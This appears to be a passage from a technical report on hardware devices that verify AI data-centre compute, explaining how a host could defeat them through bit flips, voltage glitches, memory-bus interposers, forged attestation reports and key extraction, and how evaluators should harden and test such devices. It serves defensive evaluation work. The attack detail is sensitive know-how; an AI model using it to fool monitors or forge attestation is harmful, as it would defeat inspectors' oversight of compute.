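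These results don't carry over directly to the largest AI data centres. Lin and colleagues found no flipped bits on the newer workstation cards they tried, or on a data-centre GPU with HBM, the stacked memory that chips such as the H100 use. This doesn't prove that HBM is safe, because they tested only an older generation of it and a different access pattern might still flip bits.

In these experiments, the attacker is an ordinary user who wants control of the computer. A host already has that control, so it would be more interested in corrupting a count or log that the inspector's software keeps in the GPU's memory. It could also use the crashes as an excuse to remove a monitored GPU. After repeated errors, the A6000 marked itself as defective within 18 hours, which would make it eligible for replacement under warranty, and the GPU's own error record would support the host's story.

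Some proposed devices would use a neural network to classify what a data centre is doing. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, cite an attack that cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. An inspector would notice such a large drop by running a few test cases, so a host would prefer errors that affect only certain inputs. Other bit-flip attacks aim for errors of this kind.

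### What a host would aim at

The best target depends on what the device reports. The table gives one useful fault for each of four common functions.

| Function | Useful fault | False result | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | A flipped bit near the top of the number | 1,500,000 operations become 451,424 | A total lower than in the last report |
| Clock | A corrupted time or date | Undeclared work appears to predate the agreement | Reports out of order |
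| Threshold test | A skipped jump to "fail" | A fake warhead passes | Nothing in the report itself |
| Signing | An error in half of an RSA signature | The host can forge any report | An invalid signature, if it ever reaches the inspector |

Skipping instructions is a poor way to attack a counter, because each skipped addition lowers the total by only one. To hide a million operations, the host would need a million successful glitches. Flipping the bit worth 1,048,576 from 1 to 0 would hide that many with a single glitch. But targeting that exact bit may require a laser, and an inspector who receives frequent totals would see the count fall.

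A threshold test is more exposed because it makes one decision and shows only the outcome, so with an information barrier the inspector sees no number that could look suspicious. The host could also attack the threshold itself. Glaser and colleagues accepted a plutonium ball if its score was below 30, and flipping one bit can turn 30 into 1,054. Many fakes might then pass until someone restored the correct value.

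A valid signature doesn't reveal these errors if they happen before the device signs the report. An evaluator therefore has to follow the data from the sensor to the signature and check every step for a fault an attacker could use.

A fault in the signing step can do the most lasting damage because it may reveal the signing key. A host that alters a count or a test result may have to repeat the attack for each report, but one that has the key can forge reports without touching the device again.

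## Working out what one compromised device gives away

A host that extracts a signing key has attacked only one chip, but the damage may spread to the whole verification scheme. An evaluator can work out how far by following the key from the chip to everyone who relies on it:

1. List every secret that someone in full control of the chip could read, and what each one can sign or decrypt.
2. Find out which devices the host could impersonate with it: just this one, every device that shares the key, or any genuine chip of the same model.
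3. Check which periods a forged report could cover. If the inspector stores reports as they arrive, a key stolen in June can't change the reports from May.
4. Check whether a software update, a new key or a new chip would shut the host out again.
5. Work out what the inspector would notice during the attack and afterwards.

AMD's server processors are a good test case, because researchers have published attacks on several generations of them and AMD has replied in public.

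### One glitch in AMD's security processor

AMD's EPYC server processors contain a separate security processor, which is the chip's root of trust and signs its attestation reports. It also manages the keys for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. SEV is meant to prevent a data centre's administrators from reading customers' data. An inspector could likewise use it to run monitoring software on the host's servers without the host being able to read the software's data.

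In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked the security processor's first check. When the power comes on, permanent code in the chip loads a public key from a memory chip on the circuit board and compares its hash with a stored value. The chip then uses this key to decide which firmware may run. The researchers substituted their own key and briefly lowered the voltage during the comparison. Occasionally the chip accepted their key and would then run any firmware they had signed with it.

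They attacked one processor from each of the three generations that supported SEV at the time. The table shows the results after they tuned the attack to each one.

| Generation | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% |
| Zen 2 | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% |
| Zen 3 | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% |

Buhren and colleagues report average waits for a success of between 13.5 minutes (Zen 1) and 46.5 minutes (Zen 3). Each attempt took just over three seconds, so one would expect waits of about 27 and 41 minutes from the success rates alone. They warn that the successes were unevenly spread over time, so they cannot give a reliable upper limit on the wait. The Zen 3 rate is also based on only six successes, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the measured one.

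The equipment cost about $42, and the first success took less than six hours on each processor. A host could blame an outage of that length on a power failure.

Once the researchers controlled the security processor, they could make it ignore a virtual machine's ban on debugging and so decrypt the virtual machine's memory. Attestation still succeeded, because changing the processor's firmware does not change the measurement of the virtual machine. If the inspector's software chooses which records to spot-check, the host could read its choices in advance. The researchers could also extract the signing keys, which is worse for the inspector because the host can then forge reports elsewhere.

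### Why newer firmware did not help

Early versions of AMD's SEV gave each chip one permanent signing key that nobody could revoke. In a later version, SEV-SNP, AMD tied the key to the firmware's version number so that an update would make a stolen key useless.

The method uses a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The chip starts from a permanent secret *s*₂₅₅. For firmware version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, it applies *H* repeatedly:

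*s*_*v* = *H*^(255 − *v*)(*s*₂₅₅)

Version 5 gets a secret that the chip has hashed 250 times, and version 8 gets one hashed 247 times. Version 8 could hash its secret three more times to obtain the one for version 5, but version 5 can't go the other way. If someone finds a flaw in version 5 and steals its key, the inspector can insist on version 8. (The real scheme repeats this for several pieces of firmware.)

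But the version number is only a field in the firmware's header, and the chip accepts it because AMD has signed it. After the glitch, the chip accepted the researchers' signature instead, so they could label their own firmware version 255. The chip then released *s*₂₅₅ without hashing it. From this they could compute the Zen 3 chip's signing key for every firmware version, including those AMD had not yet written.

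An update gives the chip a new key, but the attacker can compute that one too. AMD also could not repair the check with an update, because the code that performs it is permanent.

According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, AMD replied in 2021 that the attack mattered little in practice because it requires physical access to a server. Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* reports Robert Buhren's answer that nobody has to tamper with machines in the data centre. An attacker can extract the keys from another processor of the same generation and use them to pose as a genuine machine.

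This matters a great deal if the inspector accepts reports from any genuine AMD chip, because the host could then buy one processor and glitch it in its own laboratory without ever touching a monitored device.

AMD has since changed its hardware, but it is unclear how much this helps. AMD says that integrity checks in newer EPYC processors "may deter" voltage glitches, according to a notice summarised in *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), an entry in Vulners' database of security flaws. Another AMD notice from the same day, listed in Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), concerns a glitching attack on a Zen 4 desktop processor. An evaluator should therefore test the exact model that the device uses.

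### Reading the memory bus

Three attacks published in 2025 reach the same goal without glitching the chip. Each uses a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between the processor and a memory module, and the processor computes correctly throughout.

The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the connection can therefore recognise when a value is repeated at an address, which may be enough to work out a secret key. An interposer can also redirect the processor's requests to a different part of memory.

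| Attack | What the interposer does | Memory | Protection it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Reads encrypted data | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Redirects requests | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Reads encrypted data | DDR5, the newer type | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |

TDX is Intel's counterpart to SEV. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the DDR5 attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

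Chuang, Seto and colleagues used second-hand parts to build the equipment for such attacks for under $1,000, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. *TEE.fail*, their paper, mentions an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

Intel acknowledges that WireTap and Battering RAM can be used against SGX attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. SGX and TDX rely on the same Intel-signed component to certify their attestation keys, so the researchers could use this one key to forge reports for either, making unprotected software appear protected.

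On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key that ordinary cryptographic software was using inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not extract the attestation key. For an inspector, losing a signing key may be just as damaging, because monitoring software that signs its reports with its own key would keep that key in the same kind of memory.

Secret, a blockchain network, keeps its users' transactions confidential with a master key shared by all the machines that validate them. The researchers extracted a private key from one of these machines and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the entire network's confidential data. They didn't need to forge an attestation report, so an evaluator who had looked only at the attestation key would have missed this attack.

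### A GPU report from another computer

Nvidia's GPU confidential computing works only together with a protected virtual machine on the CPU, such as one using TDX or SEV-SNP (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report and sets up encryption keys with the GPU. If the host forges the CPU's attestation, a remote inspector can't tell whether this software ever ran.

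Chuang and colleagues used a forged TDX attestation to pass Nvidia's checks while running workloads without any protection. They could also present another computer's GPU report as their own. They did this without extracting the identity key that Nvidia burns into each GPU.

A host could keep one properly configured server to produce genuine GPU reports while other machines do undeclared work. The inspector would see a valid report from a real Nvidia chip, but a different chip would be doing the work. An evaluator therefore has to find out what links each GPU report to a particular computer and workload, and whether that link would still hold if the CPU attestation were forged.

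The demonstration used applications built with one toolkit, Phala Network's dstack, so another design might link the reports more securely. But Nvidia's signature on the GPU report can't provide that link by itself.

### Physical attacks are out of scope for the vendors

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gives the same reason for not responding to redirected memory requests. Intel also calls the three attacks out of scope. It says its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data.

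Intel points out that a stricter mode on newer Xeons gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But that mode is meant to detect altered data, and TEE.fail only reads data. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption hardware in current processors.

Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia uses a different threat model, which covers an attacker who listens in on the connection between the CPU and GPU, but not one who opens the GPU package and probes the connection to its memory. The GPU leaves the data in that memory unencrypted.

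These exclusions make some sense for cloud computing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the cloud company usually owns the machine and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. AMD's model distrusts the company's software but trusts the company not to attack the hardware physically. A customer who mainly fears hackers or a dishonest administrator may accept this, since the company employs guards and has a reputation to protect.

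In a verification scheme, the guards work for the host, so an inspector who relies on them is trusting the party the device is supposed to check.

A scope statement also doesn't show how difficult an attack is. AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* rates a glitching attack on the security processor in its Ryzen desktop chips as high severity, although it too requires physical access. In the device's own threat model, the evaluator should list every attack the vendor excludes and write next to each one what will stop or expose it. If any of these entries stays blank, the device isn't ready for an untrusted host.

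### Attacks and fixes in 2026

AMD has sometimes issued fixes for physical attacks anyway. In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, it announced firmware updates against BadRAM, an earlier attack in which a memory module misreports its size. Asad and colleagues write that the firmware now checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and that attestation reports show whether the check was completed. Battering RAM gets past the check because it starts redirecting requests only afterwards.

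AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) disclosed another physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD again called the attack out of scope, but it had already released fixes for server processors from Zen 3 to Zen 5. A bit in the attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix. An inspector should insist that this bit is set, but a host that already has the signing key can set it in a forged report.

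Attackers no longer always need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the permanent secret of a Zen 3 server processor using only software. They exploited an old flaw in the permanent start-up code together with weak protection of the stored secret. As with the 2021 glitch, they could then forge valid reports for any firmware version.

The server's owner can still carry out the first step of this attack by reinstalling firmware from before the 2021 updates, then extract the secret and forge a report that shows the latest version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls that first step a legacy problem that the updates solved. When Shen and Qin reported the weak protection of the secret, AMD answered that no action was necessary because an attacker would have to exploit the old flaw first. That requirement gives an inspector little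 protection when the host can choose which firmware to load.

Two other attacks from 2026 work on virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that one, Fabricked, succeeded every time, required no physical access and could forge attestation reports. *Staleus* (2026) describes how malicious management software can read and alter the memory of a virtual machine that has passed attestation. AMD's threat model covers malicious management software, so the company can't dismiss these attacks as physical.

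### Separate keys and a list of devices

Giving each device its own key is the simplest way to limit the damage if the host extracts the key from one chip in a scheme with, say, 200 devices.

| What the inspector accepts | What the host can forge |
|---|---|
| A key that all devices share | Reports from all 200 devices |
| Any genuine chip of the right model | Reports from any number of devices, including ones that don't exist |
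| Only the 200 keys on the inspector's own list | Reports from one device, if its key is on the list |

AMD's processors already have separate keys, and their certificates identify the individual chip. Asad and colleagues note that AMD also offers cloud providers an alternative key whose certificate hides the chip's identity. An inspector should refuse reports signed with that key, because it could not match them to its list.

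It should also compile the list itself from devices it has examined. Chuang and colleagues recommend something similar and report that several blockchain services are starting to accept only processors known to be in secure places.

A list doesn't help much if a single device, like the box on the data cable, monitors everything.

### Revoking a stolen key

An inspector who learns that someone has extracted a key can remove it from the list of trusted keys. AMD also publishes a list of revoked certificates, which anyone checking an attestation report should consult. But a host that steals a key has no reason to disclose the theft, and the signatures it forges will be valid.

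The inspector may not know which keys to revoke. If someone publishes a cheap attack on a whole generation of chips, any of the 200 devices could be affected. Revoking every key would stop the monitoring, but revoking only one would leave the other 199 devices in doubt. The two sides should agree in advance who will replace the devices, how quickly, and what the host may do in the meantime. Splitting the devices evenly between two unrelated chip designs would also help, because if one design had a flaw, the half using the other might be able to stay in service.

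The inspector should not leave revocation entirely to the manufacturer. A host government that controls the manufacturer could delay adding a compromised device to the revocation list, or revoke uncompromised devices to interrupt the monitoring.

### Binding the key to the running code

Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the signing key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. In simplified form, the chip would compute

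*k* = *H*(*s*, hash of the firmware)

where *s* is the permanent secret. The researchers could still have glitched the chip into running their firmware, but the chip would then have computed a key that belonged to that firmware. The inspector would have had no certificate for this key and would have rejected the report. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, has published a similar scheme called DICE.

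The drawback is that every update changes the key, even one that only fixes a harmless bug, so someone has to issue new certificates each time. The chip also can't compute the keys of older versions, as it currently can with SEV-SNP. This is inconvenient for a cloud company with many thousands of servers, but it would matter less for a verification device, because the inspector has to approve every update anyway.

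Binding the key to the code works only as long as *s* stays secret. One of the two methods that Shen and Qin describe reads the permanent secret directly. A host that used this method on a chip whose keys are bound to code could hash a copy of the approved firmware and compute the correct key. Shen and Qin therefore also call for stronger hardware protection for the stored secret.

It also doesn't help against attacks after start-up. The approved firmware has the correct key while it runs, so a host could still try to extract the key by glitching the signature calculation or watching the memory.

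### Linking the key to a place

Intel suggests that machine owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A cloud customer can use this to confirm that a machine belongs to the company it has chosen. An inspector would learn only that the machine belongs to the host.

An inspector could also measure how quickly the device replies. Suppose a trusted computer near the site sends the device a random number and gets back a signed answer within a millisecond. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so whoever signed the answer is within 150 kilometres of that computer. The test would expose a host that signs its reports in a distant laboratory, because the answers would arrive too late.

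The method can't distinguish the device from a laptop in the next room that holds a copy of its key. The inspector also has to allow time for the real device to compute the signature. If that takes a millisecond, a host with a much faster computer could be up to 150 kilometres further away without being noticed.

### What an inspector can find on site

During a visit, an inspector can check that the listed device is connected to the cable and that nobody has attached anything to it. Some attacks require the host to leave equipment in place. For example, the interposer has to stay between the processor and the memory to keep redirecting memory requests, so a surprise visit has a reasonable chance of finding it.

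The host needs to extract a key only once. It can then remove its equipment, and six months later the inspector will find a normal device that responds correctly to every query. Whether any traces remain depends largely on the device's enclosure and seals.

The inspector can limit how long a stolen key is useful by replacing the device at each visit with one that has a new key. With a visit every three months, the host would have to repeat the attack four times a year. The inspector could also have a laboratory check the old devices for traces of an attack.

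The device can also keep a numbered log of everything it signs. The inspector reads the log on site through a direct connection and compares it with the reports received over the previous months. Any reports the host forged on another computer with a stolen key will be missing from the log, so the host would also have to alter the log inside the device to hide the forgery.

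## Hardening the device against faults and measuring the result

A host that has extracted a signing key can remove its equipment before the next inspection, so it is better to stop the glitch that would expose the key. Designers can add countermeasures to the chip's circuits and software. These make an attack slower, more expensive or easier to notice, but none makes a chip immune to faults, so an evaluator has to measure how much they help.

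### Sensors for voltage and clock

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor with built-in memory, that sells for about a dollar. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures Part 1* (2025) describes its four glitch detectors. Each contains two storage cells that should always hold the same value. If a glitch flips one cell, the values differ and the chip resets. If it flips both, a delay in one cell's circuit makes the values differ at the next clock tick. Other chips compare the incoming clock with their own oscillator or ignore external clocks.

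IOActive, a security company, glitched the supply voltage while the chip ran a simple counting program. An attempt succeeded if it disturbed the program without setting off a detector. At the lowest of four sensitivity settings, the highest success rate was almost 14%, and the next setting gave no better protection. The rate was still nearly 7% at the third setting but fell to about one in 625,000 at the fourth, the most sensitive.

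IOActive's equipment made about 30 fault-injection attempts per second, so a success took less than six hours on average despite the low success rate. At the same success rate, the average would be 72 days if the chip needed ten seconds to restart after each attempt. An evaluator therefore needs to know the time per attempt as well as the success rate. IOActive also had ideal conditions, including a program that constantly repeated the vulnerable instruction. It thinks a real attack of this type could take months if the software has its own protections.

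A sensor reacts only to what happens at its own position and on its own supply line, so a laser or a small coil can disturb another part of the chip without triggering the sensor. A Trojan could also switch the sensor off. Very sensitive sensors may react to ordinary disturbances in the power supply, and each false alarm interrupts the monitoring.

### Checks in the software

Programmers normally assume that a processor executes their instructions correctly, as Yuce and colleagues point out. Hardened software doesn't rely on this.

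The simplest method is to make every important decision twice and continue only if both results are "yes", so that skipping a single instruction is not enough to bypass the check. But repeating a comparison doesn't help if an earlier fault has already replaced the data, because both comparisons will use the same wrong data.

Programmers can also choose values for "pass" and "fail" that a fault is unlikely to confuse. If 0 means "fail" and 1 means "pass", one flipped bit turns a failure into a pass. Programmers can instead use two 32-bit patterns that differ in at least 16 places, and have the program treat everything except the exact "pass" pattern as a failure. An attacker would then have to flip at least 16 particular bits. A random value would match the "pass" pattern about once in 4.3 billion tries.

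Real faults aren't completely random, however. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) describes a memory in which laser faults produced bytes of all 0s or all 1s, so neither value should mean "pass". The patterns used to encode the result also give no protection if the attacker skips the instruction that acts on the result.

Random delays make it harder for an attacker to time a glitch. If a vulnerable instruction can come at any of 1,000 clock ticks with equal probability, a glitch at a fixed time will hit it once in 1,000 runs on average. The attacker can make more attempts or try to measure the delay. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that measurements of the RP2350's physical behaviour can reveal its random delays.

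Checking a signature before releasing it, as Boneh and colleagues suggested, stops their attack on RSA. In the example with *N* = 55, the device would calculate 29^3 mod 55, get 24 instead of the message 2, and withhold the faulty signature. The attacker could still use a second fault to skip this check. The check also doesn't help if the fault changed the report before the device signed it, because the signature on the false report will be correct.

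### Two processors that compare results

Some chips contain two processors that run the same program, and a circuit that compares their outputs and raises an alarm if they differ. The second processor often runs a few clock cycles behind the first, so a single short disturbance hits them at different steps. But if a fault changes the data before either processor receives it, both will calculate the same wrong result. The attacker can also target the comparing circuit.

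Duplication doubles the computation for a device that uses a neural network to classify a data centre's work. Rahaman and colleagues instead propose monitoring the network's internal activity for unusual patterns. Their monitor detected up to 98% of bit-flip attacks on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models, and occupied less than 4% of the chip's area. Its overhead doesn't rise with the number of flipped bits, whereas error correction needs more check data for each additional error. The missed attacks matter most to an inspector, because a host can practise on its own copy of the device until it finds an attack that the monitor misses.

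### What the device does after an alarm

The RP2350 can reset itself when one of its detectors reacts. This stops the current attempt, but the host can try again as soon as the chip restarts. A stricter device counts alarms and erases its keys after, say, ten. If every failed glitch set off the alarm, a host with a success rate of 1 in 625,000 per attempt would have about a 1 in 62,500 chance of succeeding before the keys were erased.

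The counter must then withstand any tampering by the host. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* (2026) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Berlin defeated a similar limit on Windows computers. After 32 wrong PINs, the security module allows only one more guess every ten minutes, so trying all six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. On many machines, it stores the count in a separate memory chip. The researchers restored older copies of the count, which reduced the worst case to about 20 days. Some memory chips are designed to prevent this, but the researchers used a voltage glitch to extract the key that protected the counter in one such product.

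The counter should therefore be inside the protected chip. The chip should also record each sensitive operation before it begins, because a host could cut the power as soon as an alarm sounds.

Erasing the keys also gives the host a way to stop the monitoring and blame a power surge. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance how many such incidents will count as suspicious.

### From 41 minutes to 22 days

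Requiring two faults in the same run can slow an attack down enormously. If one attempt takes *t* seconds and each of *k* necessary faults succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average time is

*t* / *p*^*k*

The attack on AMD's Zen 3 processor succeeded in 6 of 4,653 attempts of about 3.14 seconds each, so one fault takes about 41 minutes on average. If the chip had required two such faults, the average would be about 601,000 attempts, or 22 days. With three, it would be 46 years.

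Even with an average of 22 days, the host has a 10% chance of succeeding within the first 2.3 days. The estimate is also very sensitive to errors in *p*. If the true rate is twice the measured one, the average drops to 5.5 days.

The biggest weakness is the assumption that the faults are independent and the attacker needs luck for both. Abdellatif and Hériveaux, in *DeepCover DS28C36*, tested a security chip used in a hardware wallet, a device that stores the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. They spent several weeks firing single laser pulses at every part of the chip and never obtained the protected data. They then recorded its power consumption 100,000 times with the protection on and 100,000 times with it off. The recordings differed at two moments, presumably when the chip checked the protection setting. With one pulse at each of these moments, they extracted the data 99% of the time.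 If each pulse works 99.5% of the time, needing two hardly slows the attacker down.

An attacker may also be able to find the right timing for each fault separately. If each of two faults has 1,000 possible timings, trying every pair takes a million attempts, but finding one timing and then the other takes at most 2,000. The attacker can do this only with some sign that one fault has worked even though the whole attack has failed.

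Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023), in *Oops..! I Glitched it Again!*, used partial successes of this kind against microcontrollers from NXP that store a security setting twice and compare the copies. They measured how often several voltage glitches succeeded in one run:

| Faults in the same run | Success rate | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 2 |
| 2 | 2.52% | 40 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 435 |
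| 4 | 0.0003% | 333,000 |

Here the formula would have overestimated the attacker's chance of success. If four faults were independent and each succeeded 45.1% of the time, all four would succeed together in about 4% of attempts, roughly 14,000 times the observed rate. One possible reason for the difference is that the voltage recovers slowly after each glitch, which makes the next one harder to control. Even at the observed rate, an attacker making one attempt per second would need only about four days on average to succeed with all four faults.

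One fault can also defeat two checks if they share the same data. An evaluator should therefore have the laboratory attempt the double fault and measure the result. The calculation is useful mainly for deciding how long the test has to run.

### Five attacks on the RP2350

Raspberry Pi tested its countermeasures publicly in August 2024 by offering $10,000 to the first person to read a secret 128-bit number from a locked RP2350. The number was in antifuse memory, which stores each bit by permanently changing a structure in the chip. Secure boot blocked unsigned software, and the debugging port was off. Besides the glitch detectors, the chip had a coprocessor that adds random delays and checks that the program runs its steps in the right order. According to IOActive, two outside companies had tested secure boot and the detectors for months before the release.

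Nobody won in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a company it had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks.

| Class | Found by | What happened | Why the defences missed it | Revised chip |
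|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Aedan Cullen | The chip read wrong security settings and reopened its debugging port | The detectors don't monitor the memory's separate supply | Fixed |
| Voltage | Marius Muench | A skipped instruction made the chip restart into unsigned software | The chip was running on a slower clock than the one the detectors were calibrated for | Fixed |
| Laser | Kévin Courdesses | The chip checked the signature of approved software, then ran other software | The pulse did not disturb the detectors | Fixed |
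| Electromagnetic | Hextree | Two faults in one run left part of the memory unlocked | The pulses affected only a small area | Fixed |
| Ion beam | IOActive | The laboratory opened the chip and read stored bits in pairs | The chip did not have to make an error | Not fixed |

Cullen's attack exploited a defence against this type of glitch. The chip read a known value close to each reading of its security settings, so that a wrong result would reveal a power failure. But the designers had not foreseen that the memory would keep returning the known value if the power dropped just after the chip had read it. The chip then used that value as its security settings, which happened to allow debugging.

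They had also underestimated some attacks they knew about. Raspberry Pi says it now thinks less highly of its glitch detectors, and that multiple faults and lasers were easier to use than it had thought. Keysight's *Security Highlight* reports that Courdesses's home-made laser system shows such equipment can cost less than €1,000. An ion-beam machine with an operator rents for $400 to $600 an hour, so three eight-hour days would cost about $10,000 to $14,000.

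In July 2025, Raspberry Pi released a revised chip with changes to the wiring and the permanent start-up code. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says these changes fix the four fault attacks but not the ion-beam attack. That attack shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is 1. A designer can therefore store every 0 as 01 and every 1 as 10, because both pairs give the same reading. Raspberry Pi also recommends storing a larger block of such pairs and computing the secret from the block's hash, in case someone learns to read single bits.

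Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (September 2026) reported another successful laser attack, this one by Ledger Donjon, the security team of a hardware wallet company. The team switched the debugging features back on and read the secret. Hackaday doesn't say whether the chip was an original or a revised one. An inspector who uses the RP2350 should find out which version was attacked and check the revision printed on every chip.

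Raspberry Pi launched a second challenge with the revised chip, offering $20,000 for recovering an encryption key from measurements such as the chip's power consumption, rather than by injecting faults. After almost six months without a winner, it made the attack easier by removing the random changes in the order of operations, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). It also extended the deadline to 31 October 2026, and does not seem to have published a result since. The lack of a reported winner is some evidence that the encryption is strong, but one reader commented that the prize was too small to attract people with the necessary skills.

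### OpenTitan's published tests

OpenTitan is a root of trust with a public hardware design, so outsiders can study its circuits as well as its software. Chromebooks already use it, and Google plans to use it in its data centres. In OpenTitan's threat model, the attacker has the chip in hand, so the model suits a verification device better than AMD's and Intel's threat models do.

The project tests for faults at several stages. Before manufacture, while corrections are still cheap, engineers simulate faults in the design and attack a version of it running on an FPGA. One such analysis found critical weaknesses in an unprotected encryption block, and the project received countermeasures for that block. Engineers then test the finished chip, because an FPGA doesn't reproduce the chip's electrical noise or analogue defences.

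lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* describes more than 230 tests for fault injection and for leaks through physical signals. (lowRISC is the non-profit company that manages the project.) Some of them disturb a single type of instruction, while others target complete cryptographic functions. The test software is public, so the host and the inspector could each run it in their own laboratory and compare results. It also produces a signal that tells the equipment when to inject the fault. This makes the test harder to pass than an attack in the field, which is what an inspector wants.

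Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, worked with Google and lowRISC to attack the finished chip with lasers and other methods. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* says the tests assumed a very strong attacker and led to better test tools. But it gives no success rates, numbers of attempts or list of remaining weaknesses, so a reader can't calculate how long an attack would take.

The RP2350 therefore has the more informative public record, although people have broken it repeatedly. OpenTitan has the better design process and the more suitable threat model, but an inspector who wants to use it should ask for the full laboratory report or repeat the tests.

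Another open chip shows that publishing a design doesn't remove its flaws. In December 2025, Ledger Donjon began testing TROPIC01, a chip for storing secrets, and by late January it had used a laser to make the chip run unauthorised software. A hardware barrier still protected some of the secrets. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's engineers then found a way past this barrier. They told Ledger Donjon that a way existed, and Ledger Donjon then found one too.

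### Commissioning a test

An inspector should settle four conditions with the laboratory before the test begins, because they determine what the result means.

Tropic Square puts the cost of suitable laser equipment at over €30,000, while Courdesses managed with a fraction of that. Electromagnetic tools have also become cheaper, and O'Flynn's *PicoEMP* describes one that costs less than $50 to build. If the device has to resist attacks by a state, testing should include lasers and ion beams whatever they cost.

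The laboratory needs enough chips to destroy some while practising. A host can also practise on chips it buys, and attack the installed device only after mastering the method. The laboratory should therefore report the success rate on a fresh chip and how often the attack damaged the chip or set off an alarm.

The laboratory should have enough time to change its approach. Abdellatif and Hériveaux would have reported that the chip was secure if they had stopped after the first few weeks.

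The laboratory should have the source code, the circuit design and the list of known weaknesses, since a host may have them too. Keysight, which tests chips commercially, says that 20 lines of code often contain about 20 places where a fault could help an attacker. Finding them without the code takes far longer. Access to the inside of the chip also helps explain results. *FaultDetective* notes that experiments without it give only probabilities and unexplained faults.

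A certificate cannot replace such a test. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes how one laser pulse allowed a wallet card's password to be reset. The card's chip was certified to EAL6+, a very high level, but the decisive check was in the card maker's own software. Nilov replied for the card maker in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report* that the attack requires possession of the card, preparation of the chip, laser equipment and expertise. A host state could have all of these, though a thief might not.

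### Reading "not broken"

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Suppose a laboratory makes a million attempts at 30 per second, which takes just over nine hours, and none succeeds. The success rate could still be as high as three in a million. A host working at the same speed would then succeed after about three hours on average.

If no attack succeeds during a test, the result generally rules out only average attack times shorter than about a third of the test. To show that a host with 90 days alone with the device has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the laboratory would need about 5,300 device-days of failed attempts, which it could accumulate by attacking 100 devices in parallel for 53 days.

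A laboratory test covers only the attacks that the laboratory tried, with the settings it used. In IOActive's test of the most sensitive detectors, one series of attempts failed completely, but a later series over a slightly wider range of settings had some successes. Nor do millions of failed voltage glitches show whether a device can resist lasers. A report of "not broken" means only that a particular team did not succeed with the equipment and time it had. An inspector can compare that team's effort with what the host could manage, but can't treat the result as proof that no attack exists.

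The result also goes out of date. Hériveaux recounts that a single laser fault broke a family of security chips in 2020, and a double fault broke the next version in 2021. After another revision, he found three new weaknesses. The manufacturer had changed only the permanent software and kept the same circuit, including the memory that was its weak point. An inspector should repeat the test after every revision and whenever someone publishes a new method, and the agreement should specify who pays for the repeat tests.

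## Enclosing, sealing and watching the installed device

The host can have the installed device for years, much longer than the few weeks a laboratory may spend attacking a chip. The inspector therefore wants to keep the host away from the chip, or at least find out if the host has reached it. A good enclosure does this for the whole circuit board, including chips that could not resist a glitch on their own and memory connections that an interposer could read.

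### Preventing access or discovering it

A seal only records that someone got in, while a lock is meant to keep people out (Johnston, 2006, *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*). *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for computers between tamper resistance, which makes access slow and expensive, and tamper evidence, which leaves a trace that an honest party can find later. A device can also use sensors to detect an attack as it happens, and erase its keys in response.

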